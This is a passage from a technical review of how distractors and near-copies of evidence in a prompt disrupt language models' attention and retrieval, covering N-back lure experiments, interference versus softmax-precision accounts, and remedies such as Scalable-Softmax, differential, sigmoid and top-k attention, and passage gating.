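However, the block both removes the distractors' content from the head's output and frees their attention weight for other tokens, and both effects could matter. As the number of distractors rose from one to five, the relevant image's share of question tokens' attention to images fell from 57–66% to 23–39%. Setting the distractors' value vectors to zero without changing the attention weights would remove their content but not the competition. Comparing that with a full block would indicate how much of the harm comes from attention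 weight lost to the distractors.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *The Intrusion Pathway*, using irrelevant text that offers no rival answer. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers a model's output score for "Berlin". Blocking attention to the irrelevant text in about ten heads, 1% of the total, recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. It also largely preserved the benefit of helpful text.

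These heads normally attend to the question and the first token, and the irrelevant text drew some of that attention away. The heads then supported the right answer less, mostly because the question contributed less to it rather than because the irrelevant text directly reduced that support. This resembles competition for weight, even though the irrelevant text is nothing like a near-copy of the evidence.

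But direct attention to the irrelevant text explains only part of the drop in the right answer's score. When Kukreja and colleagues blocked the final position's attention to that text across all the middle-layer heads, the score rose by at most 0.17. When they replaced those heads' outputs with those from a run without the irrelevant text, they recovered 41 to 90% of the lost score. Much of the interference must therefore have reached these heads indirectly, through tokens that earlier layers had altered.

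Shifting attention to the right place can also improve accuracy very little. *Tinted Frames* (2026) raised vision-language models' attention on the correct image region to the level seen when the same question was open-ended, but accuracy on a general reasoning benchmark rose by only about 1.3 points. Gong likewise found that sharper attention barely helped in a memory task.

When a model reasons before it answers, distractors mentioned in its written reasoning can also compete for attention. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, added objects to pictures and asked what the main object was. In one case, a fishing rod next to a musical instrument led Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to answer "Fish". The researchers then kept the written reasoning fixed and blocked the final answer's attention to the words describing distractors.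 This raised accuracy, while blocking attention to the words about the target lowered it. Bae and colleagues caution that the block stops only direct attention, and that information about the distractors may already have spread to other tokens in the reasoning.

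## Can a model attend to the evidence and still answer wrongly?

When Guo and colleagues forced attention onto the current value in Qwen2.5-14B, the answers hardly changed. Some errors may therefore arise after the heads have found the right item. Gong calls this explanation the interference account, in which the content of other items mixes with the right item's inside the model and corrupts the readout. The competing precision account, a version of the softmax account, holds that the right item scores too little above its neighbours, so weight spills onto them and the model reads the wrong item. Gong tested the two accounts against each other on a task with single letters.

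### The letter task

Psychologists use the N-back task to measure working memory. A person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier, called the target. In 2-back, the last letter of "r, t, k, r" is not a match, because the letter two back is t. The r three back is a lure, this task's form of near-copy, because it repeats the current letter at the wrong distance.

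Gong gave the task to 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each sequence had 24 letters and four lures. The prompt included three solved sequences and the correct answers to all earlier letters, so a model could not build on its own mistakes. The score is the sensitivity $d'$, which measures how far apart a model's responses to matches and non-matches lie, in units of their spread. Guessing or always answering "no match" gives 0. The median $d'$ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, the models wrongly answered "match" to 79% of the lures that were one position off, but to only 4% of other non-matches.

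Errors on lures fit both accounts, and earlier studies favoured different ones. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (Gong and Zhang, 2024) proposed that attention itself causes the limit on working memory. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) found that better models tended to put more attention on the letter they had to retrieve. This attention, as measured in the study, peaked at 72% in Qwen 2 72B but stayed under 10% in both Llama 3.1 models. Hu and Lewis could not explain the difference.

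*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026), later retitled *In-context superposition*, argues for interference. It reports that pretrained models hold several items in overlapping representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones, rather than simply copying the relevant item from the prompt. Performance improved when the researchers suppressed some of the irrelevant content themselves. The models' errors were also biased towards recent items, but Gong points out that the precision account predicts errors on neighbouring items too.

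The accounts differ on what should happen inside the model when it errs. If the problem is precision, attention should be off target, and sharpening it should help. If the problem is interference, attention should be on target even when the model errs, and removing the other letters' content should help more than sharpening attention.

### Missed matches and false alarms

To find the heads that matter most for the task, Gong copied head outputs between pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter. For the five most important heads, Gong then added up the attention from the current letter to each of three lines in the prompt, the target's line and the lines just before and after it. Gong counted the heads as on target if the target's line received at least as much attention as either neighbour.

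When models missed a true match, the heads failed to attend to the right item in a median of only 16% of cases at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. In 41 to 57% of misses, the heads attended to the right item, but a classifier trained on correct trials already read the wrong answer from their outputs. In another 27 to 43%, the classifier read the right answer from the outputs, but later layers lost it. These misses are the clearest evidence that a model can attend to the right item, retrieve the right information and still answer wrongly.

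The medians hide some large exceptions, however.

| Misses with attention off target | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 14 models | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68% | 51% |

At N = 3, the two largest models were off target in about half their misses. Larger models spread the task over more heads. Disabling the ten most important heads lowered $d'$ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models but only by 0.2 to 0.5 in Qwen2.5-14B, so five heads may not represent what the larger models do. Either way, the finding about misses rests mainly on models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

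"On target" is also a weak condition. A head meets it by giving the target's line 0.80 of its weight, but also by giving that line 0.10 and each neighbour 0.05. Some of these misses could therefore involve a large loss of attention to the target without any change in its rank.

In false alarms to lures, unlike in misses, attention usually goes to the wrong place. In 91 to 96% of these false alarms, a line next to the target, typically the lure's, received more attention than the target. The heads seem to search for the current letter, which on these trials is at the lure. The lure therefore matches the query better than the target does, like the irrelevant sentence in *NOLIMA* that contained the question's keyword. This makes these trials more important than the misses for an account of near-copies.

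But attending to the lure doesn't always lead to an error. On non-matches that the models answered correctly, the heads were on target only about 25% of the time. A model can attend to the lure and still reject it if it represents that the letter is at the wrong distance. A probe of the residual stream shows that the models had this information but didn't use it when they answered wrongly. At N = 2, the probe separated matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers did so only slightly better than chance. The probe also correctly classified 95% of the lures that the models had wrongly called matches.

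### Sharpening attention or erasing the other letters

Gong then changed the models' computations and measured the effect on $d'$. To sharpen a head, Gong divided its attention scores by a temperature of 0.67 before softmax, which made every margin about 50% larger. To erase letter content, Gong found the directions in the residual stream that distinguish the 20 letters. Then, for each current letter, Gong reduced the component in those directions at every layer for every earlier item except the target.

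| Change to the model | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Disable the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Erase half of the distractors' letter content | +0.60 |
| Erase all of the distractors' letter content | +0.46 |
| Erase random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Erase the target's letter instead | −1.54 |

Erasing half the content raised $d'$ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In Qwen2.5-14B at N = 3, $d'$ rose from 1.60 to 3.38. Gong also tried Xiong and colleagues' narrower suppression, which removes a single direction, and got a median gain of 0.11.

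The difference between sharpening and erasing makes sense if many heads write distractor content into the residual stream. In a simplified model of the readout, let $S$ be the signal that separates matches from non-matches. Let $\beta$ be the bias from distractors, which is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". If we remove a share $\alpha$ of all distractor content, then

$$d' = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

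where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance that distractors cause and $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance from everything else. Take $S = 3$, $\beta = -1$, $\sigma_D^2 = 3$ and $\sigma_z^2 = 1$, which give a $d'$ of 1.00. If one head writes 5% of the distractor content, even perfect attention in that head raises $d'$ only to 1.06. Halving the content from all heads raises it to 1.89. The same formula predicts that complete erasure should work best, which it didn't, and Gong acknowledges that the model doesn't explain this.

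For near-copies, the comparison is less decisive than these numbers suggest. Sharpening increases the lead of whichever item scores higher. If the target scores 3 and the lure scores 4, the lure has 73% of the weight they share, and sharpening raises this to 82%. So when a near-copy outscores the evidence, the softmax formula implies that sharpening will make matters worse. The failure of sharpening therefore counts against the idea that weight merely leaks away from a leading target, but the wrong item could still be in the lead.

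Erasing letters alters the keys as well as the readout, so a lure with a fainter letter should match the query less well and lose attention weight. This loss of weight may explain much of the gain, because the erasure cut the median false-alarm rate from 23% to 9% but raised the rate of detected matches only from 81% to 83%. Erasing letters only from the value vectors, with the attention weights frozen, would separate the two effects. Like the attention bias, the erasure requires knowing the right item in advance.

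### Why a second layer removes the limit

The precision account came from work on a very small transformer with one attention layer and no residual stream. Gong shows why such a model struggles to tell matches from non-matches. Its output is a weighted average of the letters' value vectors, so with fixed weights its decision is the sum of a contribution $f$ from the current letter and a contribution $g$ from the target. The two matches, (b, b) and (k, k), have a combined score of $f(b)+g(b)+f(k)+g(k)$. The two non-matches, (b, k) and (k, b), have the same combined score, so no readout of this kind can score both matches above both non-matches.

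A one-layer model can therefore detect a match only if its attention weights depend on the letters, and the target must then compete with every other position for attention. When Gong replaced the attention of trained one-layer models with a fixed mix of the current letter and the target, $d'$ fell to about zero, even though the mix always included the correct target.

In a two-layer model with a residual stream, a head in the first layer can copy the target's letter into the current position. The second layer can then compare the two letters without competition from the rest of the sequence. Small two-layer models with learned position codes reached a $d'$ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N, while the one-layer model fell from 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6. The copying step needs a way to single out a specific distance, and $d'$ stayed between 1.3 and 1.8 when the position code only favoured nearer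 tokens.

The pretrained models have at least six layers, so their architecture doesn't impose this limit. Their heads may still be imprecise, because the models may never have learned the copying step from training on ordinary text.

### Why redirecting attention can still work

These results are compatible with the finding that an attention bias repaired most old-value errors in several models, because redirecting attention is a different test from sharpening it. A bias towards the current value can turn a negative margin into a positive one, which no change of temperature can do.

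The readout also has more work to do in N-back than in the update task. In the update task, the value a head fetches is the answer, so extra weight on it directly supports that answer. In N-back, the answer is "match" or "no match". The model has to fetch a letter, compare it with another and check the distance between them, and each of these steps can fail even when attention puts its weight on the right letter.

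The two studies largely agree about near-copies. In both, attention tended to favour the near-copy when it misled the model, and a probe could still read information that would have prevented the error. The most likely explanation is that the near-copy attracts the search and the readout then fails to use this information.

### From letters to passages

In N-back, a lure differs from the target only in position. Passages usually differ in content too, like the sentences about the river and the lake. N-back is therefore more like a request for the last of many values, or for the second poem about tapirs, than like ordinary retrieval. Its sequences are also short, with one-token items, so we can learn little from them about dispersion in long prompts. Gong cautions that the findings about particular heads may not hold in models larger than 14 billion parameters.

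Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, ran a related test using prompts that combine instructions with a retrieved passage. For example, the instructions may require a vegan dessert while the passage gives a classic tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone. Across nine models, 25.7% of answers followed the instructions when the passage conflicted with them, compared with 78.2% when the passage repeated them. Much of that gap comes from the help a supportive passage gives, because the models followed the instructions only 32.7% of the time with no passage.

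The harm could come from either the attention weights or the value vectors. For attention outputs near the start of the answer in a conflicting run, the researchers replaced the weights, the values or both with those from the supportive run. They then measured how far the model's preference moved back towards valid answers. The table gives the effect of replacing only the weights or only the values as a share of the effect of replacing both.

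| Model | Values replaced | Weights replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68% | 12% |
| Llama-2-13B | 65% | 12% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 9% |

In this setting, the content of the tokens matters far more than their attention weights, but the experiment's design makes that result more likely. The supportive text's values add information that supports the valid answer, which reweighting the conflicting text's tokens can't do. When a prompt contains both the evidence and a near-copy, the right content is already present, so weights could matter much more. The intervention also changed few answers. When the models continued writing after it, the share of valid answers rose by 5.9 percentage points for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen3.

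The location of the harmful content is more relevant to near-copies. Jiang and colleagues identified directions in the value contributions that distinguished conflicting runs from supportive ones, and removed them. Removing directions found in tokens outside the retrieved text repaired the preference about four to six times as much as removing those found within it. The conflict had evidently spread to other tokens as the model read the prompt, so a head can attend to a harmless-looking token and still pick up the distractor's influence, much as Kukreja and colleagues found with irrelevant sentences.

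### Words that become likelier just by appearing

A distractor can raise the probability of a wrong answer even when the prompt contains no evidence for it to compete with. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-2 XL and four Llama models complete sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of". They put a similar fact about something else, an unrelated fact or a single random word before each sentence. In every condition, the models became more likely to output words from the added context. Adding the word "Promotion", for example, made it a more likely answer to a question about the colour of mangoes. Such words usually start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the added context could multiply it by 10 to 100. The researchers call this effect contextual entrainment. It was stronger for false statements than for true ones, so its size depends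 partly on meaning.

The effect depends on attention heads, although it doesn't require competition with evidence. For each type of fact, Niu and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a small set of heads whose removal weakened the effect. Each set contained 3 to 11% of the model's heads. For capital cities, removing 36 heads lowered the distracting word's average output score from 12.99 to 8.01, slightly below its score without any context. The model's performance on other tasks changed little.

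It is less clear how often entrainment causes errors. When the context said that Iraq is in Asia, Llama placed Greece in Asia too, but when the context was only the word "Asia", its top answer was still "Europe". Across the test set on capital cities, the right answer had an average rank of 1.00 with and without the distracting context, so entrainment changed almost no answers.

Entrainment also favours the correct answer, because that answer is in the prompt. It boosts every word in the prompt, so it can't determine whether the model gives 4821 or 7350 as the river's code. It may help explain why wrong answers so often come from the prompt instead of being invented, but something else must cause the model to choose one value over the other.

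### Several routes to the same item

That choice can go wrong before a head fetches anything, in the information that guides its search. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models connect items in lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". Asked what Tim loves, a model can find the answer by three routes:

- The *positional* route finds that Tim is in the fourth group and fetches the item from that group.
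- The *lexical* route fetches the item from the group that contains the word "Tim".
- The *reflexive* route uses a pointer to "tea" itself, which the model formed in earlier layers.

The reflexive route is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?", because "Tim" comes first and can't record that "tea" follows.

To tell the routes apart, the researchers wrote a second prompt in which Ann loves pie and is in the second group. They asked what Ann loves, copied the residual stream at the end of that prompt into the first prompt just before retrieval, and let the model finish. The positional route leads to jam, which is in the second group of the first list. The lexical route leads to ale, because Ann loves ale in the first list, and the reflexive route leads to pie.

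The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the remaining answers came from groups near the indicated position. The lexical and reflexive routes gave sharper signals there. A formula that added up all three routes, with the positional signal spread over neighbouring groups, reproduced the output distribution of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 95% similarity. A formula with a single exact position reached 44%, less than the 50% from giving every group equal probability.

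This suggests that a model may have trouble telling rival statements apart. Two sentences that give different codes for the river both contain the word "river", so the lexical route can't separate them. The model has to rely more on position, and the positional signal is blurred in the middle of a list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test this directly, because their lists contained no repeated items. Their intervention also makes the routes point to different items, whereas in an ordinary prompt the routes agree and can correct one another. A blurred positional signal therefore needn't cause frequent errors.

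Blurred positions also make it harder to tell a failure of precision from interference. If the query encodes a position only vaguely, a neighbouring item will get a high score and therefore much of the attention. The measured weights would look like a failure of precision, even though the fault lies in the information that produced the query.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Well before these studies, researchers argued about how much attention weights reveal. The early dispute was mostly about recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of each word's importance. In film reviews, the rank correlation with one such measure averaged 0.37. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that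 gave nearly the same output. For one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the network still gave a 1% probability that the review was positive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced those alternative weights. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, a model that weighted every word equally scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained models to make similar predictions with different weights, and tested whether those weights could guide a simpler network. On film reviews, this network scored 0.700 with the alternative weights and 0.905 with the original ones, though on a medical dataset both sets of weights did equally well. They defended attention as one possible explanation of an output, not the only one. They also noted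 that shuffling the weights was much more likely to change the output when the task was to find a name in a news article. Of these tasks, that one is the most similar to finding evidence in a prompt.

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to (*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, 2020). With this change, a sink with a weight of 0.80 and a vector of length 0.1 counts for 0.08, while evidence with a weight of 0.20 and a vector of length 1 counts for 0.20. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists other proposals, such as sparser attention, and cites researchers who asked why anyone should rely on attention when direct measures of a word's importance exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews later positions, including the view that the answer depends on the task.

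Later work has settled part of the dispute. Attention sinks show that a weight alone doesn't measure a token's influence. Vector length isn't enough either, because equally long value vectors can support opposite answers, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do in the example with the two codes. Interventions have also shown that the balance between weights and values varies across cases that Liu's attention mass can't distinguish. In the two Pythia heads that Guo and colleagues examined, the weights changed on errors and the values barely did, while Jiang and colleagues found mostly the reverse.

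## Do sharper attention, other normalisations or fewer rivals remove the errors?

The attention bias that repaired most old-value errors depended on knowing the right answer in advance. Practical remedies, which can't rely on that, change how a head turns scores into weights, how the model learns its scores, or which passages it reads. The softmax account predicts the effect of each change, so each remedy also tests the account.

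### Lowering the temperature

A temperature $\tau$ divides every attention score before softmax, so a margin of $m$ becomes $m/\tau$. The evidence then has a weight of $1/(1+e^{-m/\tau})$ against a single near-copy.

| Margin over the near-copy | Weight at $\tau = 1$ | Weight at $\tau = 0.9$ | Weight at $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
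| −1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

A temperature below 1 helps when the evidence leads, does nothing at a tie and does harm when the near-copy leads.

Gao and colleagues set the attention temperature to 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B, on Natural Questions prompts that mixed filler with related passages, and accuracy fell at every share of related passages. The account predicts a gain, because the evidence had on average outscored both the filler and the related passages. With the same typical margins as before, the corrected formula shows the evidence's attention mass rising from 0.80 to 0.91 when all the distractors are filler, and from 0.10 to 0.13 when a tenth of them are related.

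Their explanation is that the model learned all its parameters at a temperature of 1, and that changing it afterwards disrupts computations tuned to that setting. This is plausible, especially since they didn't limit the change to retrieval heads. Sharpening heads that do other jobs could do more harm than sharper retrieval does good. A related passage could also have outscored the evidence on some questions without this showing in the average margins, and a lower temperature makes those cases worse. The result therefore rules out an easy remedy, but we learn little from it about why near-copies cause errors.

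Sharpening a few selected heads barely helped in the letter task either. When Gong changed the temperature of every head, a value above 1 gave the best sensitivity in 19 of 30 combinations of model and N, and a value below 1 did so in only two. Tuning to the training temperature does not seem to be the whole explanation, since a value of 1 should then have been best most often. Lures often outscore the target in this task, and a higher temperature shrinks their lead, which may be why slightly flatter attention did better.

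### Scaling scores with the length of the text

A fixed temperature can't counter dispersion for long, because the margin that the evidence needs grows with the number of tokens. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, makes the sharpening depend on the length $n$ of the text:

$$w_j = \frac{n^{\,s z_j}}{\sum_i n^{\,s z_i}} = \frac{e^{(s\log n)\, z_j}}{\sum_i e^{(s\log n)\, z_i}}$$

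Here $z_j$ is the ordinary attention score and $s$ is a number that each head learns. The only change to the model is multiplying each query by $s \log n$.

Dividing by the evidence's term, as before, shows why this counters dispersion. A competitor at margin $m$ now adds $n^{-sm}$ to the denominator, so about $n$ filler tokens at that margin add $n^{1-sm}$. If $m$ is larger than $1/s$, this total shrinks towards zero as the text grows. A head that scores the evidence far enough above everything else therefore keeps nearly all its weight on the evidence at any length.

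A single near-copy at margin zero adds $n^0 = 1$, however long the text is. The next table gives the evidence's weight when a prompt contains one near-copy and the other tokens score 5 below the evidence. It uses $s = 0.43$, which Nakanishi uses in an illustration.

| Margin over the near-copy | Softmax, 1,000 tokens | Softmax, 100,000 tokens | Scalable-Softmax, 1,000 tokens | Scalable-Softmax, 100,000 tokens |
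|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In every row, the filler becomes negligible but the near-copy still matters. In the last row, the near-copy has 2.7 times the evidence's weight under ordinary softmax at either length. Under Scalable-Softmax, it has about 20 times the evidence's weight in the shorter text and about 140 times in the longer one. These figures are for fixed scores, and a model trained with Scalable-Softmax would learn different ones.

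Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then tested them on longer texts that contained a sentence giving a "special magic number" for a city. The model with Scalable-Softmax still retrieved the number fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed beyond short texts. In prompts of 8,000 tokens, no attention head in the standard model put much weight on the number.

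Part of this gap may reflect how well each model tolerates a change to its position codes. Before testing, Nakanishi raised the base of the rotary position codes 50-fold without further training, which hurt the standard model's predictions even on short texts. Switching to Scalable-Softmax after training, or for the last eighth of it, gave only part of the benefit.

The test has one hidden number and no near-copies. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that Scalable-Softmax helps models with either of two position codes handle longer texts, but this result too is about length. Gong tested Scalable-Softmax on near-copies, in one-layer models trained on the letter task, and performance still declined as N grew.

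### How much sharpening would a near-copy require?

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, provide a way to calculate this. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens that score within $t$ of the highest score, including the top token itself. They define

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

and show that $\Lambda$ sets the scale at which softmax changes behaviour. If a factor $\beta$ multiplies all the scores, their proof implies that the top token's weight is at least $1-\Lambda/\beta$ whenever $\beta$ exceeds $\Lambda$. As the text grows, a factor that becomes very small relative to $\Lambda$ lets the gap between the two largest weights vanish.

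With a thousand filler tokens that score 10 below the evidence, $\Lambda$ is $\log(1001)/10$, or 0.69. With a million such tokens, it is 1.38. One near-copy that scores 0.5 below the evidence gives $\log(2)/0.5$, or 1.39. By this measure, adding that near-copy requires as much extra sharpening as going from a thousand filler tokens to a million. Five such near-copies raise $\Lambda$ to 3.58. At an exact tie, $\Lambda$ is infinite, and no sharpening factor can give any token a weight greater than one divided by the number of tied tokens.

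A rule based only on length therefore can't suit every prompt. Earlier proposals multiply scores by factors that grow like $\sqrt{\log n}$, $\log n$ or $(\log n)^2$, and Hayase and Karakida show that each follows from different assumptions about how scores cluster near the top. The best power of $\log n$ also varied across their tests. At two and four times its training length, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted books and scientific papers best with powers of about 2 to 2.5. In a small GPT model that learned a factor for each length, the learned powers were below 0.5.

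Between 3 and 9% of the attention patterns they examined had an exact tie for the top score. They excluded these patterns from their averages and did not check whether the tied tokens belonged to competing statements.

Length-dependent scaling has the clearest record of practical use among the changes to the formula. Qwen's 2023 models apply a factor based on $\log n$ beyond their training length. YaRN, a 2023 method for extending a model's context, applies its factor to both queries and keys, so the score is multiplied by the factor squared. Hayase and Karakida describe such scaling as widely used, but they evaluated it only on ordinary text, so we can't tell from their results how well it works with near-copies.

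### Subtracting a second attention map

*Differential Transformer* (2024) compares its method to noise-cancelling headphones. Each head computes two sets of attention weights from separate queries and keys, then subtracts one set from the other. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) writes the output as

$$\left[\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \lambda\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right]V$$

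where $\lambda$ controls how much of the second map to subtract. Weight that both maps give to the same irrelevant tokens cancels out.

For a near-copy, the result depends on whether the second map distinguishes it from the evidence. Suppose the near-copy leads in the first map and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The table compares a second map that treats the two alike with one that picks out the near-copy.

| Passage | First map | Second map, treats both alike | Result | Second map, picks out the near-copy | Result |
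|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Near-copy | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| All filler | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

In both cases, the subtraction removes most or all of the filler. In the first, it also raises the ratio of the near-copy's weight to the evidence's from 1.33 to 1.5. In the second, the evidence overtakes the near-copy. Unlike a lower temperature, differential attention can reverse a lead, but only if the model has learned some feature that distinguishes the two passages.

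*Differential Transformer* reports substantially better retrieval of key information and fewer hallucinations than a standard transformer. The method removes "attention noise", which *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), a later variant, defines as excessive attention to irrelevant context. Neutral filler and near-copies both fit that definition, so a model could score better on retrieval without getting better at separating the evidence from near-copies. The method also needs considerably more computation and memory than a standard model with the same number of parameters.

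### Sigmoid and top-k attention

Sigmoid attention removes the competition by giving each token a weight of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which depends only on its own score $s$. In the example of the two secret codes, the river's code scores 4 and the lake's scores 3, so their sigmoid weights are 0.98 and 0.95. The lake sentence does not reduce the river sentence's weight, but the head passes on the two codes at nearly equal strength, whereas under softmax the right code had 2.7 times the weight of the wrong one.

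This makes sigmoid attention a good test of why near-copies cause errors. If they do so by taking weight from the evidence, a sigmoid model should make fewer errors. If the cause is the near-copies' own content, the errors should remain and could even increase.

Top-k attention, which keeps the $k$ highest scores and ignores the other tokens, should prevent dispersion but not near-copy errors. Suppose $k$ is 10, and the evidence again scores 10 above each of 14,360 filler tokens. Its weight rises from 0.61 to almost 1. With 1,000 filler tokens and five near-copies at a margin of 0.5, the evidence's weight stays at 0.25, because the near-copies are among the ten tokens that remain. If ten or more near-copies outscore the evidence, it gets no weight.

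Gong tested sigmoid and top-k attention on lures, in one-layer models trained from scratch on the letter task. Both performed better than softmax, and their performance declined less between N = 1 and N = 6. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of normalisation matters when near-copies are present.

But weaker competition from lures may not be the reason. If it were, models that score the target's position further above its neighbours should produce fewer false alarms to lures. Across 300 softmax models, this margin was almost uncorrelated with those false alarms (−0.03) and with sensitivity (−0.05). Sharpening the trained models' attention also made most of them worse, because a one-layer model uses the weight on other positions to detect whether two letters match.

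The decline also occurs without softmax. Gong trained a selective state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of attending to each earlier token. Its sensitivity fell from 8.2 to 2.9 over the same range of N. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, solved the task at every N when its memory was large enough. Retrieving items by their content may therefore cause interference even without a fixed total weight to divide among them.

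These models are tiny, and adding a second layer removed the decline, so the results are weak evidence about large language models. Larger sigmoid models can be trained, since the earlier finding of no attention sinks covered models of up to a billion parameters, but that finding did not involve near-copies.

Some open models use another kind of sparse attention. In Gemma 3, for example, some layers attend only to a window of recent text. A window excludes tokens by position rather than by score, so a near-copy inside it still competes for weight, and the layer can't attend to evidence outside it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the attention formulas of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether differential, sigmoid or top-k attention contributed to the recent gains on tests such as MRCR.

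### Training against distractors

If sharpening can't reverse a near-copy's lead, training might prevent it by teaching the model to score near-copies lower. *Focused Transformer* was an early attempt that mixed in keys from other documents during training. Only the current document's keys reliably help to predict the next token, so the usual training loss favours lower scores for the others. This is a form of contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell useful examples from useless ones. But the other documents were unrelated to the current one, so the method teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text rather than to distinguish between two sentences about secret codes.

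Ghaffari and colleagues propose a loss aimed at close distractors. In simplified notation, it is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} - a \log w_E + b \sum_i \max(0,\; s_i - s_E + m_i)$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two added terms and $w_E$ is the evidence's weight in competition with the distractors. The last term penalises any distractor $i$ that scores less than $m_i$ below the evidence, with a larger required margin for distractors that are easier to confuse with it.

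The middle term already concentrates on near-copies. When a distractor's score rises slightly, $-\log w_E$ rises at a rate equal to that distractor's weight. In the example, the lake's code has a weight of 0.27 and the word "rain" has 0.01, so training would push the lake's score down about 20 times as hard. A model learns much less from random filler, which is a reason to include near-copies in the training data.

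Ghaffari and colleagues have not trained a model with this loss. It requires examples in which someone has labelled the evidence, and it can only work if something in the text identifies the right statement. When one code is for the river and the other is for the lake, the noun does this. If a prompt gives two codes for the river and nothing distinguishes them, training the model to prefer the labelled one could at most teach it a habit, such as favouring the first statement.

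A wider margin also wouldn't guarantee fewer errors. If the errors come mainly from the readout, this loss could improve the attention scores without changing the answers much.

### Removing passages before the model reads them

The remaining option is to keep competing passages out of the prompt. Ghaffari and colleagues tested a search step, called a "gate", that selects passages from a long prompt before the model reads it. They took 100 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs two supporting passages, and added other passages to make prompts of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 answered each question once with the full prompt and once with only the 16 passages that BM25 ranked highest, in their original order.

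The table gives the share of exactly correct answers.

| Prompt length | Median number of passages | Gate kept both supporting passages (%) | Correct, full prompt (%) | Correct, with gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 29 | 94 | 66 | 64 |
| 32K | 232 | 92 | 65 | 65 |
| 128K | 930 | 86 | 59 | 64 |
| 256K | 1,857 | 82 | 59 | 58 |
| 512K | 3,711 | 79 | 57 | 59 |

GPT-4.1 lost almost no points up to 32,000 tokens, then lost 8 points between 32,000 and 512,000. The gate made no statistically significant difference at any length.

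At 512,000 tokens, the gate made little difference overall because its gains and losses almost cancelled. The gate kept both supporting passages for 79 questions, and GPT-4.1 answered 56 of these correctly with the gate and 47 without it. The gate lost at least one of the passages for the other 21 questions, and GPT-4.1 answered 3 of these correctly with the gate and 10 without it.

If $r$ is the share of questions for which the gate keeps the evidence, overall accuracy is

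$$A = r\,A_{\text{kept}} + (1-r)\,A_{\text{lost}}$$

A stricter gate may raise $A_{\text{kept}}$ by removing more competitors, but it lowers $r$. Ghaffari and colleagues try to derive this trade-off from their extreme-value theorem by adding the chance of losing the evidence to the theorem's upper limit on accuracy. That addition raises the limit, so it can't represent a loss of accuracy. The trade-off is real, but the evidence for it comes from the experiment.

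When the gate kept 192 passages instead of 16 at the longest length, it retained all the evidence for 93% of questions, and accuracy rose to 64%, compared with 57% for the full prompt. The 95% confidence interval for this 7-point gain runs from 0 to 14 points (p = 0.09). The shortened prompt had only about 25,000 tokens, so even if the gain is modest, the model would need much less computation.

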